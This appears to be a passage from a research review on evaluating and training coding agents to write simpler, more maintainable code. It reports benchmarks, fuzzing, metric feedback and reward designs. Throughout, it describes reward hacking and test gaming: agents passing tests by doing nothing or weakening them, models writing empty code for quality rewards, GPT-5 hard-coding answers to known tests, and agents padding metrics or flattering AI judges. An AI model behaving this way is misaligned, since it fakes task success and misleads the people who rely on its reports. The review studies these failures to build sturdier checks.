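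| Model | Coverage, asked to clean up | Coverage, asked only to repair | Recovery, asked to clean up | Recovery, asked only to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5 | 37.2 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7 | 32.7 | 64.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0 | 21.8 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

The agents repaired nearly as much of the software when they weren't asked to clean up, but they left most of the obsolete code in place. This is better evidence of what agents do unprompted than commit histories are, because the researchers controlled the instructions. Agents may notice even less obsolete code in ordinary projects, since most dead code doesn't make any tests fail.

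Agents do better when they are told what to delete. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), models received a complete file and a request to delete something from it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79 percent of 200 tasks. RepoClean used different models and scoring, so the gap between its 23 percent and this 79 percent isn't a precise measure of how much harder the task is when agents must also find what to delete.

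### What tests miss

Existing tests are the most common check because projects already have them and they are easy to run. But *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving a program unchanged preserves its behaviour without performing the refactoring, so an agent can pass the tests by doing nothing. An agent that can edit the tests could also weaken or delete them.

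Tests rarely check that old code has been removed. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 bug-fixing tasks in which the developers' own fix had removed a substantial piece of code, and added a check that this code was absent. Four models passed the original tests in 63.2 percent of attempts, but passed both the tests and the new check in only 41.9 percent. Instead of deleting the old code, the models often wrapped it in a condition so that it no longer ran in the case the bug report described. Some of these solutions may be legitimate, but they leave the next developer with two paths to understand instead of one.

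Tests can reject a good refactoring as well as a reasonable deletion. *SemaDiff* (2026) points out that refactoring may make code incompatible with its tests without changing its behaviour, for example when an agent renames an internal function that a hidden test calls.

Additional behavioural tests can catch changes that the existing ones miss. Differential fuzzing, for example, runs the old and new versions on many automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) used 1,000 to 2,000 inputs per program. Between 19 and 35 percent of refactorings changed the program's behaviour, depending on the model, and the existing tests had missed about 22 percent of those refactorings. The study covered short Python programs. Its models were older, the best known being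 GPT-4o, so current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

Fuzzing still can't prove that two versions are equivalent, because it may never try an input that reveals a difference. It is also harder to use on software with side effects, such as sending emails or taking payments. Deleting a live feature changes behaviour on purpose, so someone has to decide which differences to allow. An agent that leaves the code unchanged also passes the fuzzing check.

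An agent can repeat its mistakes in the tests it writes. In one RepoClean task, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the project still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's own tests failed.

### What structural checks miss

Comparing an agent's change with the one developers made shows whether the agent removed the same code. But the comparison penalises equally good alternatives and treats the developers' mistakes as correct. It also works only for changes that people have already made, which a model may have seen in training. Shi and colleagues cite an audit in which leading models reproduced human solutions word for word. CodeTaste's rules are more flexible than a line-by-line comparison, but if a rule requires a new pattern to appear, an agent could satisfy it by using the pattern once.

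Static metrics don't need a human solution, so they can score any codebase, but agents can aim for them directly. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs from coding contests, with and without CodeScene's reports on the programs' CodeHealth. The share of refactorings that passed the tests and raised the CodeHealth score was 21 to 26 percentage points higher with the reports.

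The agent made more structural changes and fewer cosmetic ones, but its target was also the measure of success, so the result doesn't show that the programs became easier to maintain. The refactorings also introduced new coupling smells, where parts of a program depend too closely on one another. An agent could game many complexity metrics by splitting a long function into pieces that make no sense separately. As in SlopCodeBench, a better score doesn't guarantee a program that works better.

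AI judges can assess things that metrics don't measure, such as whether a name is misleading or a class has too many jobs. Their ratings depend on the model used and its preferences. Lin and colleagues try to make the ratings more consistent by first having a model write a description of the flaw for the judge to use, but they acknowledge that bias remains. Agents may learn to write whatever a judge rates highly, as Qwen's web-page models did. An agent could also add comments that praise its own design.

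### Success on a later task

The most direct check is to have someone attempt the next change on both the old and the refactored version. Researchers have already run this kind of paired experiment on agent-written code. The check follows from the definition of good refactoring and doesn't favour any particular style.

Whether a refactoring helps depends on which task comes next. Moving all the tax rules into one file helps when a tax rate changes, but not when a developer has to redesign the checkout page. A fair test therefore needs several later tasks, and several attempts at each, because agents' results vary from run to run. It should record effort as well as success, since tidier code saved Trivedi and Schmitt's agent some tokens without making it succeed more often. An agent may also easily make a change that a person would struggle with, so testing a codebase that people maintain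 requires at least some human trials, which are slow and expensive.

This check is harder to game, but an agent that can guess the next task could still build the feature in advance. That would make the later change trivial, and it would leave extra code if nobody ever wanted the feature. Keeping the tasks secret and choosing them from different parts of the software would make this strategy less useful.

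Cheap checks can come first, so that only promising changes go on to the expensive one. For the voucher clean-up, an evaluator could:

1. Run the project's tests from a protected copy, leaving out those that cover only vouchers.
2. Compare the old and new versions on thousands of generated orders without vouchers.
3. Search for voucher code that remains, and have a person look at any deletions outside that feature.
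4. Give fresh agents or developers several later tasks on both versions, such as adding a new payment method.

The first two steps catch lost behaviour, and the third catches both leftover code and needless deletions. Only the last step measures whether the shop's code has become easier to change.

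## How agents could be trained and guided to write simpler code

Researchers can use scores for code edits to train a model, or show them to an agent while it works. Both approaches have produced smaller edits and simpler functions, mostly with little loss of correctness. There is much less evidence that the resulting code is easier to change later, and some of the training rewards would discourage useful clean-up.

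### Training a model to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues put one or two small faults into each of 400 short, working Python functions, for example by changing "<" to "<=". They kept a function only if the fault made its tests fail. Because they had inserted the faults, they knew that the smallest fix was to undo them. Half of these fixes changed a single token (here a name, operator or punctuation mark), and none changed more than two lines.

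They then asked models to fix the functions and scored the repairs that passed the tests:

excess edit = d(repair, faulty code) − d(minimal fix, faulty code)

added complexity = cognitive complexity of the repair − cognitive complexity of the minimal fix

The distance *d* is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a 100-token function has one wrong operator. The minimal fix has a distance of 1/100 = 0.01. If a model replaces 21 tokens instead, the distance is 0.21, and the excess edit is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

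The excess score matches human judgement well. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs. In 95 percent of the pairs with a clear majority, they found the repair with the lower excess score easier to review. Added complexity matched their judgement 73 percent of the time.

The table shows five of the models, all at high reasoning effort. The "keep" columns show results for prompts with an added request to keep as much of the original code as possible.

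| Model | Passed | Excess edit | Added complexity | Passed, "keep" | Excess edit, "keep" | Added complexity, "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 93.0% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 87.8% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 1.02 | 83.3% | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 77.0% | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 3.83 | 78.5% | 0.23 | 2.18 |

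GPT-5.5 passed most of the tests, but its score for excess changes was four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 once deleted five lines and added 60 when a one-line change was enough. Across all 50 model settings, asking models to keep the existing code cut the average excess score from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. More reasoning had no consistent effect, and larger models didn't reliably make smaller edits.

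Much of the excess was defensive code. Among the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess, 64 percent added broad input checks or fallbacks, and 63 percent solved the task from scratch instead of patching the fault. About a third changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways that the tests missed.

For the training experiment, Zhu and colleagues used this reward:

- If the repair passes the tests, the reward is 0.1 − excess edit.
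- If it fails, the reward is −0.2.

They compared reinforcement learning with three other methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the minimal fixes. A variant trains it to reproduce the smallest of its own passing repairs. Preference training uses pairs of the model's own passing repairs and trains it to favour the smaller one. The last column is the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark.

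| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new fault types | Excess edit, new fault types | General coding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.01 | −14.9 |
| Fine-tuning on own repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.11 | −6.9 |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.09 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.05 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to spot and reverse the 14 kinds of fault in its training data, which helped little with 20 new kinds. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own attempts that work and stay small, so it can make such repairs more likely without replacing the model's way of solving problems. Two results support this explanation. The other two methods that learn from the model's own repairs also worked on new faults, and training a small add-on with the original weights frozen worked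 almost as well as training the whole model.

The habit carried over to real faults in Java programs, where the trained model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and its pass rate stayed about the same, at only 7 percent.

This reward teaches a model to limit its edits, but not to simplify code. It requires a known minimal fix, and it penalises the model for removing dead code or merging duplicates while fixing a fault. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failing one, which is tolerable when every fault has a tiny fix but would be a bad rule for ordinary work.

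### Why correctness has to come first

A model rewarded only for code quality can score well by writing nothing, because an empty file has no duplicated lines, complex functions or warnings. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, an experiment highlighted in Kadam's review. They rewarded models only for code in which an automatic checker found no problems. In early runs, the models learned to write empty code or only comments.

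Their method, REAL, therefore adds a reward for passing tests:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Code scores 1 for quality if the checker finds no problems and 0 if it finds any, and code that doesn't run scores −1. The checker for maintainability was MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent data types in Python, so the score covers only a small part of how easy code is to change.

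The table shows results on the maintainability tasks for the smallest and largest models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Passes tests, 0.5B | Passes both, 0.5B | Passes tests, 7B | Passes both, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 54.1% |
| Both | 30.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 62.0% |

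Training only for quality ruined the small model but lowered the larger one's score by only a few points, so it can cause collapse but doesn't always. The combined reward did best on both measures.

A weighted sum closes only part of the loophole. If α is 0.5, an empty program that runs without errors and fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a fully correct program with one warning. It works better to count quality only after the tests pass. The tests also have to be hard to cheat. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect code that recognises specific tests and returns the expected answers, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76 percent of tasks.

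### Shifting credit between attempts that pass

With a pass-or-fail reward, every passing attempt at a task gets the same credit. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, change this with a method called Gagar, which they tested on Xiaomi's MiMo models:

1. Have the model attempt a task 16 times, run the tests, and keep the task only if some attempts pass and others fail.
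2. Put all the attempts in one workspace, where a grading agent can read the code and run its own checks.
3. Have the grader score each passing attempt from 1 to 5 on its approach, precision, minimality, side effects and consistency with the codebase, then rank the attempts.
4. Turn each rank into a weight between 0.2 and 1.
5. Multiply each passing attempt's advantage by its weight, then scale all of them up by the same factor so that their total is unchanged.

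Here the starting advantage is just the reward minus the group's average, so the result is:

new advantage = (1 − pass rate) × weight / average weight of the passing attempts

Suppose an agent makes six attempts to fix the tax on the refund page, and three pass. The average weight of those three is 0.75.

| Attempt | Weight | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the existing tax function (5 lines) | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
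| Calls it through a needless helper | 0.85 | +0.50 | +0.57 |
| Copies its logic (80 lines) | 0.40 | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| Each of the three failures | – | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The copied version still earns positive credit, so training favours it over failing but less than it favours reuse.

Dong and colleagues compared Gagar with a pass-or-fail reward on a model with 310 billion parameters. They stopped the pass-or-fail run at step 28 because its performance was collapsing.

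| At step 28 | Pass-or-fail reward | Gagar |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE tasks passed | 50.2% | 62.2% |
| Tokens per DeepSWE task | 191,900 | 172,900 |
| Tokens per SWE-bench Pro task | 79,900 | 68,600 |

The 12-point gap on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, overstates the benefit. A fairer estimate is about 5 points, because the pass-or-fail run had scored 58.5 percent at step 20 and Gagar's best score was 63.4 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, the pass-or-fail run levelled off at about 59 percent, while Gagar reached 62.5 percent with longer training.

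Restoring the total credit in the last step helped keep training stable. Without it, penalties for failure outweighed rewards for success, and attempts grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens in 30 training steps, compared with growth from 46,500 to 69,900 when the credit was restored.

Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rank anonymised attempts at 30 DeepSWE tasks by quality. Gagar's passing attempts had an average win rate of 69.8 percent, and its attempts ranked first in 65 percent of the groups. But the judge was a model, and it applied the same five criteria as the grader used in training. The comparison therefore shows that the model learned what Gagar rewards, but not that people or agents would find its code easier to change.

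The method has two gaps that matter for maintenance. Once a model passes a task on every attempt, Gagar drops the task, so the method can't teach the model to solve easy tasks more simply. The grader also marks attempts down for unrelated refactoring, so, as with the over-editing reward, the model learns to make focused changes and leave existing messy code alone.

Grading also takes time. Claude Opus 5 took about 2,000 seconds to grade each group. A grader that the team trained itself took about 600 seconds and could run while the model attempted other tasks.

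### Which techniques held up in a controlled comparison

Many techniques for improving code use several model calls, but their developers compare them with a single call. Kadam compared ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls. One of the ten, "best-of-n", was the main baseline for the others. It generates several answers, discards those that fail the visible tests, and picks the remaining answer with the fewest static-analysis warnings.

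These are some of the results for one model, Gemma 4 31B. Every method except the single answer used four calls per task. HumanEval+ is an older benchmark of short functions, and the contest problems are newer than the model.

| Technique | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | AI judge's rating (1 to 5) | HumanEval+ passed | New contest problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
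| Single answer | 26.5 | 9.83 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Instruction to write good code | 24.7 | 8.94 | 4.03 | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Self-critique and revision | 24.6 | 9.15 | 4.21 | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Feedback from static analysis | 10.2 | 9.01 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Best-of-n | 19.2 | 8.86 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.39 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

Most techniques did no better than best-of-n. Only static analysis feedback and additional training clearly beat it, and only on the warnings they targeted. Fewer warnings didn't mean more readable code, since the judge rated code from the feedback loop lower than best-of-n code on all four models. The reinforcement learning reward required passing tests and no warnings, and the trained models did not start writing empty programs.

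Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on Gemma. Only one clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance, and 22 were clearly worse.

The effect on correctness is less certain. The large losses on HumanEval+ did not recur on the new contest problems, possibly because the model had seen HumanEval+ in training or because a score of 96 percent has much more room to fall than to rise. On whole-project tasks, though, analysis feedback cut Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 75 to 66 percent. The quality measurements come mostly from short programs, so they provide little evidence about duplication across a large codebase.

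### Measuring code while the agent works

An agent on a long task can build on a badly structured function for hours before anyone checks it. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested giving agents feedback earlier. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a program listed the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, the changed lines that the agent's own tests did not run, or both. A control group got the same general advice on writing maintainable code, but no measurements.

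The table shows the effect of adding both measurements to the advice. Erosion, the measure from SlopCodeBench, is the share of complexity in functions with complexity scores above 10. In Commit0, the other benchmark, agents rebuild Python libraries. Correctness is the percentage-point change in the share of hidden tests passed.

| Model | Commit0: erosion with advice only | Change in erosion | Correctness | SlopCodeBench: erosion with advice only | Change in erosion | Correctness |
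|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.25 | −0.07 | +4.4 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −2.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.23 | −0.10 | +4.7 | 0.53 | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.12 | −0.05 | −2.3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −5.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.31 | −0.26 | +3.3 | 0.70 | −0.69 | −2.8 |

Every reduction in erosion was statistically significant, and erosion almost disappeared on SlopCodeBench. Correctness did not change significantly for any individual model, but it may have fallen slightly on SlopCodeBench. The average change there across models was −1.7 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero. When Chapados and colleagues counted missing results as failures, the average change became −4.0 points and was significant.

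The reductions in erosion came from the complexity measurements. Coverage measurements alone didn't lower erosion, and on SlopCodeBench they raised it for three of the four models. In a third benchmark, where agents updated existing projects, the reductions were only a few thousandths because most of the code predated the agents' changes.

Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged helpers that a program used only once back into the functions that called them, only 8 to 18 percent of the difference in erosion between the groups remained for three of the models on SlopCodeBench. Splitting can still be worthwhile. In a manual check of 20 of the largest reductions, 17 came from dividing the code into sensible, testable parts. The total number of branches also fell by 14 to 21 percent for those three models on SlopCodeBench, but barely changed for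 two of them on Commit0.

### A reward based on later tasks

All of these scores stand in for the thing that matters, which is how well the next change goes. A more direct reward would use correctness as a gate and then add a bonus for success on hidden later tasks that start from the agent's code:

- If the protected tests fail, the reward is 0.
- If they pass, the reward is 1 + *b* × the share of later tasks that fresh agents complete.

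Suppose *b* = 0.5 and fresh agents complete 70 percent of the later tasks when they start from the 5-line tax fix and 60 percent from the 80-line copy. The rewards are then 1.35 and 1.30. Any passing attempt scores higher than any failing one, and the reward can still favour simpler code when every attempt passes. It would also credit a useful clean-up that a penalty on edit size would discourage.

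The bonus would require many extra runs. If 8 of 16 attempts pass and each is tested on four later tasks with two tries per task, the total rises from 16 runs to 80. The bonus would also be noisy. With eight later runs per version, the standard error of the difference between success rates of 70 and 60 percent is about 24 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 180 runs per version. Training can use noisy rewards because it averages over many tasks, but the true differences may be much smaller than 10 points, as they were for passing code in Pan and colleagues' three-change sequences. At first, the bonus would probably reward hidden correctness more than simplicity, because the disadvantage of agent-written code in that study came mostly from code that was already broken.

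Assigning credit gets harder as the sequence of changes grows. A later task may fail because it is hard, because the maintaining agent made a mistake, or because the inherited code was confusing. Giving every version the same tasks and the same unchanging maintainer allows a fair comparison for one patch. After five changes, any of the earlier patches could have caused the failure, and finding out which one did would mean swapping them one at a time and rerunning the later tasks. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, would also be risky when all attempts pass, because it would magnify tiny random differences in the bonus.

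Even if the agent can't guess the later tasks, it could game the bonus by writing code and notes that suit a particular maintainer model. Testing with several maintainer models, and occasionally with people, would make this harder.

Researchers have tried several parts of this design:

- Yao and colleagues, Dong and colleagues and Kadam trained models with rewards that combine correctness and quality, though Yao and colleagues used a weighted sum instead of a gate.
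- Patel and colleagues and Pan and colleagues ran later tasks on agent-written code, but to evaluate agents and not to train them.
- Chapados and colleagues propose a benchmark with long series of change requests, which would test whether code written with complexity feedback is easier to extend.

### Cheaper measures for teams

Most teams can't retrain the models they use. Even with a small open model, Zhu and colleagues needed about three hours on eight data-centre GPUs for each training run, and teams can't retrain large commercial models themselves. They can still change what they ask agents to do, what code they accept and when they clean it up.

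Written project rules are the easiest to adopt, and specific ones seem to work better than general ones. Zhu and colleagues reduced Qwen3-14B's score for excess edits from 0.123 to 0.074 by asking it to keep the original code, and to 0.024 by allowing it to change only three lines. The pass rate did not fall. A three-line limit would be impractical for a new feature, but a rule such as "don't change code outside the task" could apply widely. By contrast, when Kadam added a general instruction about quality to a single model call, maintainability warnings rose for all four models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that complexity in real projects rose less where teams had committed rules for agents, but they could not show that the rules were the reason.

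Merge checks can block a change if, for example, it makes a function too complex. The evidence for them is indirect, because Kadam, like Chapados and colleagues, gave agents the measurements while they worked instead of blocking a merge. When agents had the measurements, at least 94 percent of the functions over the limit on SlopCodeBench met it by the end, compared with at most 18 percent of those that agents edited with advice alone. The feedback messages from complexity checks made up about 1 percent of tokens or less. Coverage checks can be slow because they rerun the tests, which on SlopCodeBench added 33 to 44 percent to the time the model took. Checks should not replace human review. Kadam cites a study in which human reviewers rejected 55 percent of the revisions that had passed an automatic checker.

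Scheduled clean-up is the only one of these measures that deals directly with old code. Agents rarely do this work unprompted, but in RepoClean they removed much more obsolete code when asked. The Thoughtworks refactoring suggests starting with very large files that agents often have to read. Both are one-off exercises, so they don't show how often a team should repeat the work. Clean-up also needs good tests and a careful reviewer, since even the best model in RepoClean left most tasks unresolved.
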